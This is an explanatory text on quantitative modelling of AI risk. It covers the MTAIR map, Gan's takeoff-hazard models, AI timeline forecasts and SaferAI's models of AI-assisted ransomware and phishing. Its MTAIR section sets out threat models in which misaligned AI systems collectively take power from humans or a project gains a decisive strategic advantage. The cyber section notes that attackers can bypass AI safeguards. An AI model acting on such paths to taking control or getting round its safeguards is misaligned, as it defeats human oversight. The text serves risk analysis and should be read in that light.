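The MTAIR project built a layered model of the whole argument about catastrophic risk from AI. The model's central node is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information work that people do.

The first tier covers what people need to build HLMI. A hardware module divides a project's likely budget by the price of compute to find how much compute it could buy each year. If a government runs the project, the budget rises to about 1 percent of the richest country's GDP, as with the Apollo programme. The map then covers seven routes to HLMI, from today's deep learning to emulating a human brain. Each route generally needs both enough hardware and the right software (an AND gate), and HLMI arrives as soon as one route succeeds (an OR gate). The team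 noticed that the OR gate is likely to give a date that is too early, because it picks the earliest of several uncertain dates, while the AND gate is likely to give one that is too late, because it picks the latest. They didn't know which error was larger, so they corrected neither.

The modules in the middle of the map cover how quickly AI improves once HLMI exists, whether training gives a model goals of its own, and whether various kinds of safety research succeed. They feed into a node for misaligned HLMI, which requires that somebody builds HLMI, that nobody has aligned it beforehand, and that people can't correct it as they go.

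The last tier contains the failure modes. One is that a misaligned project gains a decisive strategic advantage. The misalignment can lie in the AI or in the people who control it. If no project gains such an advantage, humanity can still lose control in three ways:

- Slow-rolling catastrophe: AI systems pursue flawed stand-ins for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly off course.
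- Correlated automation failure: many AI systems that seek influence collectively take power from humans.
- Extreme Moloch: AI gives people and groups what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value.

The map ends at these points of no return and doesn't model the catastrophes that would probably follow.

MTAIR isn't strictly layered. Faster progress after HLMI is a shared cause of several of the conditions for disaster, because it leaves less time to correct a misaligned system, widens the leading project's advantage and makes society more likely to depend on AI.

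Some of the map's arrows mean only that information about one node helps to estimate another, so a reader needs to check which arrows are causal before using the map to predict a policy's effects.

The project quantified much less than it mapped. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes an initial version built in software that can accept probabilities, and the hardware module has a clear formula. But the team had not yet obtained the expert estimates it needed to calculate the probability of each failure mode. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* reports that the team had done only internal tests of its methods for questioning experts. In one method, people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices, so that the team can check whether they understand the terms in the same way. The team hadn't found a clear way to summarise the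 results.

The team built the map in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams. Its nodes can hold formulas and continuous quantities, so experts don't have to fill in large tables. But unlike an ordinary Bayesian network, it can't easily be used to infer causes from an observed effect.

A 2023 follow-up, the same article that described the oil platforms, put numbers on Carlsmith's six premises instead of on MTAIR's own map, using estimates from experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Multiplying each reviewer's answers together gives a median risk of 9.15 percent. But when the model fitted a distribution to the answers on each premise and multiplied those distributions, half of the result lay below 1 percent. One likely reason is the problem Bates ran into by drawing the answer to each premise separately.

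*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also reports objections from a workshop on the model. Several participants wanted to split Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment into one about whether developers build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also pointed out that developers may decide not to deploy a system if they detect that it is misaligned. A layered model would need a node for detection to represent this.

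### The Berkeley network for cyber risk thresholds

The network that Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in their paper on thresholds has a narrower purpose. It would calculate the probability that risk has reached a state such as "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable", whereas AI developers' safety policies mostly treat a cyber capability as either above a threshold or not. Their sample threshold is crossed when a model's knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up, or cause a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats defenders face.

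They illustrate the idea with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, help choose and study the victims, and automate whole campaigns. Each of these effects can become one or more nodes. Another node represents the AI-driven increase in the number of attacks. It has four states and might depend on the availability of offensive AI tools and the quality of phishing detection. A small example network includes nodes called "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering", and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

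The paper doesn't work through any probabilities for this network, but it cites studies that could supply some. In one, 54 percent of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and well above the 12 percent for ordinary phishing. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. If those rates held in practice and every detected message was blocked, 1,000 AI-written messages would lead to about 15 clicks (1,000 × 0.0275 × 0.54).

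This calculation assumes that messages that get past the filter are no more convincing to employees than the rest. But skilful writing may fool both the filter and the employees. If employees clicked on 80 percent of the messages that got through, there would be 22 clicks. The graph would then need arrows from "AI Linguistic Mastery" to both the filter's success and the employees' response.

Other evidence in the paper is harder to use. Phishing attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025, but an analyst can't attribute the whole increase to AI, since criminals already had reasons to expand. Jackson and colleagues stress the need for baselines from before and after the release of popular AI models. Anything else that changed over the same period could still confound that comparison.

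The example network also stops well before serious harm, because opening an email isn't a breach. It would need further nodes for whether the employee gives away a password and what the attackers do next. The paper cites a survey in which over 30 percent of successful phishing attacks in 2023 led to lost data or a ransomware infection. That figure would be a starting point for one of these nodes, though it probably varies a lot with an organisation's defences.

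Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate phishing to sell their products. Nodes with only "success" and "failure" leave out partial successes. There is no standard way to turn a model's evaluation scores into probabilities. Someone would also have to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. The network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

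They hope that such a network could show which defence would reduce risk the most. Its arrows would have to be causal, because adding a defence is an intervention. Organisations that buy good email filters probably also train their staff well, so a simple comparison with other organisations would include some of the training's benefit in the estimate for the filters. A company could avoid this by giving a new filter to a random half of its offices and counting how many malicious emails employees open in each half.

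## Feedback loops and change over time

The Berkeley network would need constant revision because AI keeps changing. Some of that change is self-reinforcing, since better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI. Drawing this loop directly would require one arrow from capability to research speed and another back, which a directed acyclic graph doesn't allow.

The reason is the product formula, which multiplies each node's probability given its parents. Suppose AI is strong with probability 0.9 if research is fast and 0.2 if it is slow, and research is fast with probability 0.8 if AI is strong and 0.1 if it isn't. The formula gives 0.72, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.72 for the four possible combinations. These add up to 1.49, but the probabilities of all the combinations must add up to 1.

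### Giving each node a date

The loop appears only because the graph leaves out time. An AI model can't speed up the research that produced it, but it can speed up research on its successor. The analyst can therefore unroll the loop by drawing a separate copy of each node for each year:

- capability at the end of 2026 → research speed in 2027
- research speed in 2027 → capability at the end of 2027
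- capability at the end of 2026 → capability at the end of 2027

The same three arrows repeat for 2028, 2029 and so on. No arrow leads back in time, so the graph is acyclic. Modellers call it a dynamic Bayesian network.

In an invented example, AI capability has three levels. AI helps researchers at level 1, does most of their work at level 2, and does all of it at level 3. Research is fast with probability 0.25 at level 1 and 0.75 at level 2. AI moves up one level with probability 0.6 in a year of fast research and 0.2 in a slow year. The chance of moving up is therefore 0.3 a year from level 1 and 0.5 a year from level 2. The last column shows the results without this feedback, with research fast with probability 0.25 at every level.

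| End of year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The feedback makes no difference in the first year and raises the chance of level 3 by half by the third.

Four numbers are enough for any number of years only under two assumptions. The first is that only the previous year matters. In the example, a lab that has been stuck at level 2 for five years has the same 0.5 chance of moving up as one that has just arrived. That is hard to believe, because being stuck suggests the remaining problem is difficult. Suppose the yearly chance of moving up stays the same but is unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. It averages 0.5 in the first year, but falls to 0.32 after one failure. The analyst can represent this by adding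 the problem's difficulty as a shared cause of every year's result.

The second assumption is that the tables stay the same over time. Compute growth may slow, or new ideas may become harder to find, and the 0.6 would then be too high for later years. The analyst could use a separate table for each year, but each added table would require four more estimates.

The length of each time step also limits how fast levels can change. If each step is a year and AI can rise only one level per step, it can't go from level 1 to level 3 within 2027, whatever the tables contain. If the loop could plausibly go round twice in a year, the graph needs half-yearly steps.

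### Hazard rates and the length of exposure

An unrolled graph describes the state of the world at each date, but a risk estimate also needs the danger that each period adds. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year accumulates to 0.12, and the probability of the event is:

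P = 1 − e^(−0.12) = 0.113, or about 11 percent

The result is slightly below 12 percent because the danger in a later month matters only if nothing has happened in the earlier ones.

A small hazard that lasts can be worse than a large one that passes quickly. A rate of 5 percent a month for six months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.3, or a probability of 26 percent, while 1 percent a month for five years gives 0.6, or 45 percent.

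Limits on hazard can therefore permit more risk than they seem to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to cap the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1 percent a month. If three companies stayed at that cap for 18 months, their cumulative hazard would reach 0.54, which corresponds to a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

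A hazard also need not stay constant, though the forecaster in Harms's example assumed that it would for a whole century.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines a feedback loop with hazard rates in a set of papers from late 2026. They model a "takeoff period" that starts with an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model links three quantities:

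- Compute doubles every six months. A lab divides it between serving customers, capability research and safety research.
- Capability rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.
- Safety knowledge accumulates through safety research and makes every later model less dangerous.

The loop is in the equation for capability:

speed of capability growth = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here F is capability, K is total compute and x is the share of compute used for capability research. The term φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. The square root means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. An equation like this works much like an unrolled graph with very short periods.

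At full speed, a lab uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. It completes the takeoff period in 18 months, and capability rises through the upper half of its range in about the last three months.

The hazard of losing control of AI for good is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability growth] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the monthly danger from having a model of a given capability in use. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

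Delay therefore gives researchers time to learn, which lowers the hazard of everything that follows, but it also adds months of state hazard. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only raise the risk in this model.

Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan's figures imply that a one-month pause in capability research has very different effects at different dates, if development then resumes exactly where it stopped:

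| One-month pause | Hazard added by waiting | Later hazard removed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 75% |
| at the start | 0.002 | 0.114 | 72% |
| at month 17 | 0.175 | 0.054 | 78% |

The early pause looks good because the first model is not very dangerous and nearly all the hazard lies ahead. By month 17, the model in use is far more dangerous and less than half of the hazard remains. The late pause also looks bad partly because Gan assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because the final AI can help control its successors. Without that assumption, a month's delay could protect against many later dangers too.

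A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent because Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure to produce that drop. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of government risk caps could achieve 40 percent, and Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

### How the uses of compute compete

The same uncertainty limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose it wants to cap the total hazard at 4.9 percent a month and delay no milestone by more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, the halvings take 2.9 months each, or 17.2 months in total. Full-speed development plus the permitted delay allows 30 months, so no schedule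 can meet both limits if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

Gan also describes a schedule that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed figure. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent at that level of productivity. But customers get no compute for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

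In these papers, compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab or the regulator does. This assumption is more defensible over a few years than over a few decades. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, cites one leading lab's report that it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance. But a long pause might well reduce investment in new data centres.

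Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition between three labs. Each gains from finishing early but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. They complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance would be 47 percent.

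Competition can also offset part of a safety policy's benefit. Making every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk to 54 percent, but the labs respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. A graph with only an arrow from safety spending to risk would leave out this response.

### Two models of the loop

Gan starts with AI that already automates software engineering. Other models try to forecast when that will happen and what follows. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), an influential early one, divided AI research into many tasks, estimated how much compute would automate each, and let the automated tasks speed up further research. With Davidson's settings, it put AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s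 or early 2030s.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, used a similar approach in *GATE* (2025), which models the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's model focuses on research inside a leading AI company.

| | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | investment in chips, data centres and research | one company's compute and human researchers, and trends in AI's coding ability |
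| Main loop | AI automates work, which raises economic output and pays for more AI | AI automates coding and the choice of experiments, which speeds up AI research |
| Bottlenecks | work that AI can't yet do, the cost of expanding quickly, energy and natural resources | compute for experiments, and ideas that become harder to find |
| Outputs | economic growth, investment and the share of tasks automated | dates for AI milestones and the time between them |

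Both models treat "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, as the main driver of what AI can do. Before using either model in a risk graph, an analyst therefore needs to check the assumption that compute matters only through capability.

GATE assumes a planner who chooses how much society invests to maximise the long-run value of consumption. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will need, which tends to reduce investment. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give 2034 as the date for AGI. Epoch AI warns against taking such numbers as its forecasts. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and considers the quantities much less reliable. It also advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks strange, because the software sometimes fails to find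 the best investment plan.

In the AI Futures Model, the first stage ends when AI becomes an Automated Coder, meaning that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best humans in "research taste", the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from them. After that, AI research no longer needs people, and progress depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

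The forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update, in mid-2026, shortened timelines slightly again. With another team member's settings, the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent. The update also forecast slower progress afterwards, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most software improvements.

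GATE leaves out the quality of training data, and the AI Futures Model leaves out the wider economy and the automation of chip design and production. Two of the forecasters use their judgement to shorten the later stages to account for the missing chip automation. Neither model therefore contains all the feedback loops that could matter, and neither calculates the probability of harm.

### When one number decides the answer

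A feedback loop can turn a small disagreement into a large one. Suppose AI's contribution to research speed has just doubled, and the next doubling will take a year. Each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before it:

| b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 26 years |

These values of b are plausible. The AI Futures Project's earlier model implied a value of about 0.7. Its December 2025 model has a median of 1.2 when better research taste is the only source of progress, and a 38 percent chance that b is below 1. Growing compute makes the real differences smaller than those in the table, but b still greatly affects how long people would have to respond.

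The best-known criticism concerns a similar parameter earlier in the AI Futures Model, which determines whether each doubling of AI's "time horizon" is easier than the last. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could define time horizons well enough to settle the parameter's value.

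Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33. If AI automates a fraction f of research tasks and does them very quickly, the remaining human work limits the speed of research, and research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Better software then raises f further, creating a feedback loop. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032.

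The AI Futures Project largely accepted the criticism of time horizons. Its mid-2026 update added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI now makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, his lower bound, it takes 44 months. This changes the date by less than two years, instead of 21 years.

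All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for slightly more confidence. But in a risk graph, the estimates would have shared causes. The same few people chose the parameters for each method and, according to the update, may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. One forecaster saw the results of the simple speed-up calculation before choosing his settings. Kwa's result adds only limited support, because he based his model on theirs and took many parameter values from earlier models.

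Assumptions about how a process ends can matter just as much. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that both pause capability research for 24 months while continuing safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff period, but 79 percent if the second country's danger continues until it finishes too. Reporting only one of these figures would give a very misleading picture of the agreement. For any model with a loop, it is worth varying the feedback and the stopping rule before refining other inputs.

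### Smooth equations and political reactions

The other main criticism is that equations of this kind leave out political reactions, such as a government suddenly banning large training runs after an accident, or voters turning against data centres. Capability follows a smooth path in the model because the model doesn't include people's fear of it.

The forecasters reply that they are answering a different question. The AI Futures Project now makes all its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how much governments will slow AI down. This is reasonable for a government deciding whether to intervene, since it needs to know what would happen if it didn't. Gan likewise compares rules assuming labs follow them, and doesn't predict which rules governments will adopt.

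A risk graph should treat such a date as a conditional forecast. Suppose an analyst accepts the 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if governments don't slow development, but sees a 25 percent chance that they will slow it enough to reduce that figure to 20 percent. The graph should then use a probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Even this treats the political reaction as independent of what AI does. In an unrolled graph, the analyst can add an arrow from AI incidents in one year to restrictions in the next, and from those restrictions to later research speed. The probabilities would be guesses, but the graph would allow for the possibility that rapid progress leads to a later slowdown. Modelling attackers and defenders who respond to each other requires arrows from one year to the next for the same reason.

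### When a static graph is enough

Dated copies make a graph harder to fill in and check, so it is often better to keep a static graph for one fixed period and revise it frequently. In the three-level example, the loop had no effect on the forecast for the first year. A health ministry forecasting hospital closures over the next 12 months could therefore use the latest evidence about AI's hacking skills and ignore the effect of those skills on AI research.

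A static graph also has fewer places where new evidence must be entered. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues doubt that current risk models can represent all the changing interactions between factors anyway. But frequent revision works only if some institution is responsible for it.

The static graph is the wrong choice for questions about timing. It can't show whether a pause should come now or in a year, because it would represent both with the same node. It also can't add up a hazard that changes during the period, so the analyst would have to calculate the total separately.

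How often to revise the graph depends on how fast the feedback loop could run. On Gan's full-speed path, capability covers less than a third of its range in the first 12 months and all of it by month 18. An analyst who reviewed the graph once a year would see slow progress at the first review and find the takeoff over at the second. Quarterly reviews would be safer, with an extra one whenever a new model does much better than the graph predicted.

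## Putting numbers into a graph: nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Reviewing a risk graph every quarter is practical only if an analyst can update the numbers without questioning experts again each time. SaferAI designed its cyber models to allow this. Experts estimate in advance how each part of an attack would change if AI could solve increasingly hard test tasks. When a new AI model comes out, the analyst checks which tasks it solves and looks up the corresponding risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such risk models (other papers cite the work under Barrett's name). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method.

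### Scenarios and the risk formula

Each risk model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from lone amateurs to the top cyber unit of a leading state. The team narrowed hundreds of possible combinations to nine by dropping those that seemed unrealistic or repetitive, and those in which it expected AI to make little difference. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers go after larger ones.

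All nine models use the same formula:

expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Now suppose that, with AI, there are 110 gangs making 30 attempts each, 8 percent succeed, and each success costs $1.1 million. The expected damage rises to about $290 million. (These figures are invented.)

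Keeping the factors separate helps the experts because AI could affect each one differently. It might only attract new gangs, for example, or only speed up the existing ones.

### Success as a chain of steps

The probability of success is the most detailed part of each model. It draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or reaching other machines on it. A tactic becomes a step in the chain only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Where attackers can carry out a tactic in several ways, the modellers join these with the AND, OR and choice gates described earlier. The gates have no leak, so the model treats any route the modellers left out as impossible.

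For each step, experts estimate the probability of success given success at the previous step and a given level of AI capability. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the attack succeeds:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and B is the AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

By the chain rule, the probability of success at each step should be conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the step just before is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. This works if "success at step 3" means that the attack has also got through steps 1 and 2. An expert who takes it to mean success at step 3 alone may include attackers who failed earlier, which is the mistake that made the hospital chain's product too low.

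The chain gives the total probability of success but can't be used to answer other questions about the steps. Suppose an attack has two steps. The first succeeds with probability 0.5, and the second succeeds with probability 0.6 if the first did, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.3. This calculation doesn't require the probability that the second step succeeds when the first fails, because the attack fails anyway. But without that number, the overall probability that the second step succeeds could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If a company detects that the second step has succeeded, the probability that the first did too could be anything from 0.375 to 1. A full Bayesian network would include the missing number in the second step's conditional probability table.

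### Benchmark scores as shared parents

The team looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking contests, and the fastest human team's time on each task measures its difficulty. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings.

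Each factor that AI might change has one of the two scores as a parent, so the scores act as shared causes of many factors. If an analyst doesn't know how capable the attackers' AI is, they can give each possible score a probability, and the steps will then become more or less likely together.

The graph treats the two benchmark scores as independent because both are root nodes, but a model that does well on one benchmark probably does well on the other. This is harmless when the analyst enters a known score for each, but it matters if both are uncertain. Another limitation is that the arrows from the scores represent evidence, not causes. A developer who trained a model on the answers to Cybench would raise its score, and therefore the graph's risk estimate, without helping any attacker.

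Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so in the ransomware model experts had to judge from an AI's hacking skill whether it would help a gang get a victim to pay. Some argued that AIs that were good at programming used to be good at negotiating too, but that newer training methods had weakened the connection. This was one of the steps the experts disagreed on most.

### Questioning the experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, in which a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a two-round method for collecting expert estimates. Each expert first made estimates alone. They then discussed their reasons online, in a discussion led by superforecasters (people with an exceptional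 record of accurate forecasts), and revised their estimates alone.

A typical question described a test task and asked how likely the gang would be to succeed at a certain step if this were the hardest task its AI could solve. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, experts were to assume that the AI solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. For each question, they gave:

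- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- their confidence that the true value lies between the first two

The ransomware model has ten factors that AI might change, and the team asked about each at five levels of difficulty. That makes 50 estimates per expert, or 200 numbers, in each round. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI. Skipping one such step is reasonable, because raising its chance of success from 85 to 100 percent increases the total risk by only 18 percent. But doing the same for three steps in a chain would increase the total risk by 63 percent.

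In discussion, the experts gave reasons that could not be inferred from their numbers alone. Some doubted that AI would add many new gang members, because the hardest part of joining an established ransomware group isn't technical. One group, for example, had asked recruits for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work without such a group, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement.

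Some answers suggest the task was too demanding. One expert estimated a factor's value with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently by overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, easy or hard. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

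The baseline values came from incident reports, law enforcement, security companies and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and he could only object to values that conflicted with what he already believed.

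### Turning the answers into a distribution

When experts give a best guess, they tend to report the value they consider most likely, which is the peak (mode) of the distribution they have in mind. If the distribution has a long tail on one side, its mean can be quite different, and multiplying modes doesn't give a meaningful total.

The team therefore fitted a distribution to each expert's answers. For probabilities, it used beta distributions, which can lean towards either end but never go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts, it used PERT distributions, which have a lower limit a, a mode m and an upper limit b. The mean is:

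mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's best guess is ten attempts a year and the fitted limits are 2 and 48, the mean is (2 + 4 × 10 + 48) / 6 = 15, which is 50% higher than the best guess.

The next step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. After many runs, the results form a distribution of the total risk.

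Each run uses a single expert's answers to avoid mixing optimists' and pessimists' estimates, as Bates's first simulation did. Suppose one expert estimates that there are 100 gangs and 1 percent of attacks succeed, while another estimates 500 gangs and 5 percent. If each gang makes one attempt a year, the first expects one successful attack and the second expects 25, for an average of 13. If the computer instead picked an expert at random separately for each factor, the average would be 300 × 0.03 = 9.

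Drawing from one expert at a time only partly solves the problem, because within a run the simulation still draws each factor independently from that expert's distributions. This leaves out correlated errors between steps, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the simulation's. The formula also leaves out the possibility, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge, that more gangs will attack if attacks are more likely to succeed.

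The resulting distribution describes how unsure the experts are about the *average* damage per year, not how much the damage varies from year to year. If everyone agreed that an attack costing $10 billion had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the simulation would give the expected damage of $1 billion every time, although the actual damage in any year would be either zero or $10 billion. As applied so far, the method supports only claims about expected damage, even though the methodology paper gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of the claims it supports. Estimating the chance of losing more than $5 billion in one year would require a second layer of simulation for the attacks themselves.

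This matters most for rare, enormous losses, which experts find hard to allow for when estimating an average. Both papers recommend modelling these losses separately.

### Letting language models estimate the rest

Questioning nine experts about one scenario took so much work that the team used a language model for the other eight scenarios. They wrote five profiles of imaginary cybersecurity experts, such as one who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. The team ran only one round because a second hadn't improved the estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

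For the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Such errors multiply, so if the estimates of the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage were each half the correct figure, the total would be an eighth of what it should be. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

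The estimates also sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. They should not have, because an AI that solves a harder task is assumed to be able to solve the easier ones too. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the real ones did, perhaps because they were all the same language model. Such agreement is weak evidence because the simulated experts could share the same errors, much as safeguards that share a design can share the same flaws.

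The human experts may not have been closer to the truth, since nobody has data on how a benchmark score translates into the number of ransomware gangs. But the comparison shows that estimates can agree well on the probabilities without agreeing well on the risk.

### What the models found

The team compared three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that has "saturated" both benchmarks, meaning it can reliably solve their tasks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. Saturation raised the risk further, and in most scenarios it made the estimates more uncertain.

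The finding that AI appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine models is less informative than it sounds, because the team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. In the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

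Murray and colleagues identify a second reason, which is an artefact of the method. Several of the baseline distributions had long tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the PERT example, a best guess of ten attempts with limits of 2 and 48 had a mean of 15. If the language model raises the best guess to 11 but gives limits of 5 and 17, the mean falls by 27 percent to 11, even though the higher best guess implies that AI leads to more attempts. An analyst should therefore check that the estimates with and without AI treat the tails in the same way before comparing their means.

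The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. In the power-company sabotage models, the number of attackers targeting large companies rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially at saturation, but successful attacks on the large companies rose by less.

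All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because their version has none. The models also leave out any improvements defenders make in response, including by using AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but Murray and colleagues defend them on the grounds that attackers can still bypass most safeguards and will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

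### Dividing the increase among the factors

In the invented example, AI raised the expected damage from $100 million to $290 million. The dollar amount that each factor contributed to this increase depends on the order in which the factors change. For example, the number of attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and the probability of success rose by a factor of 1.6. The rise in attempts adds $50 million if it comes first, but $80 million if it comes after the probability of success has raised the damage to $160 million.

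The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a total fairly among contributors, deals with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. It would attribute $65 million of the $140 million increase from these two factors to the attempts and $75 million to the probability of success.

Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the risk instead. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a factor that rises from B to U always adds the same amount:

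log U − log B = log(U / B)

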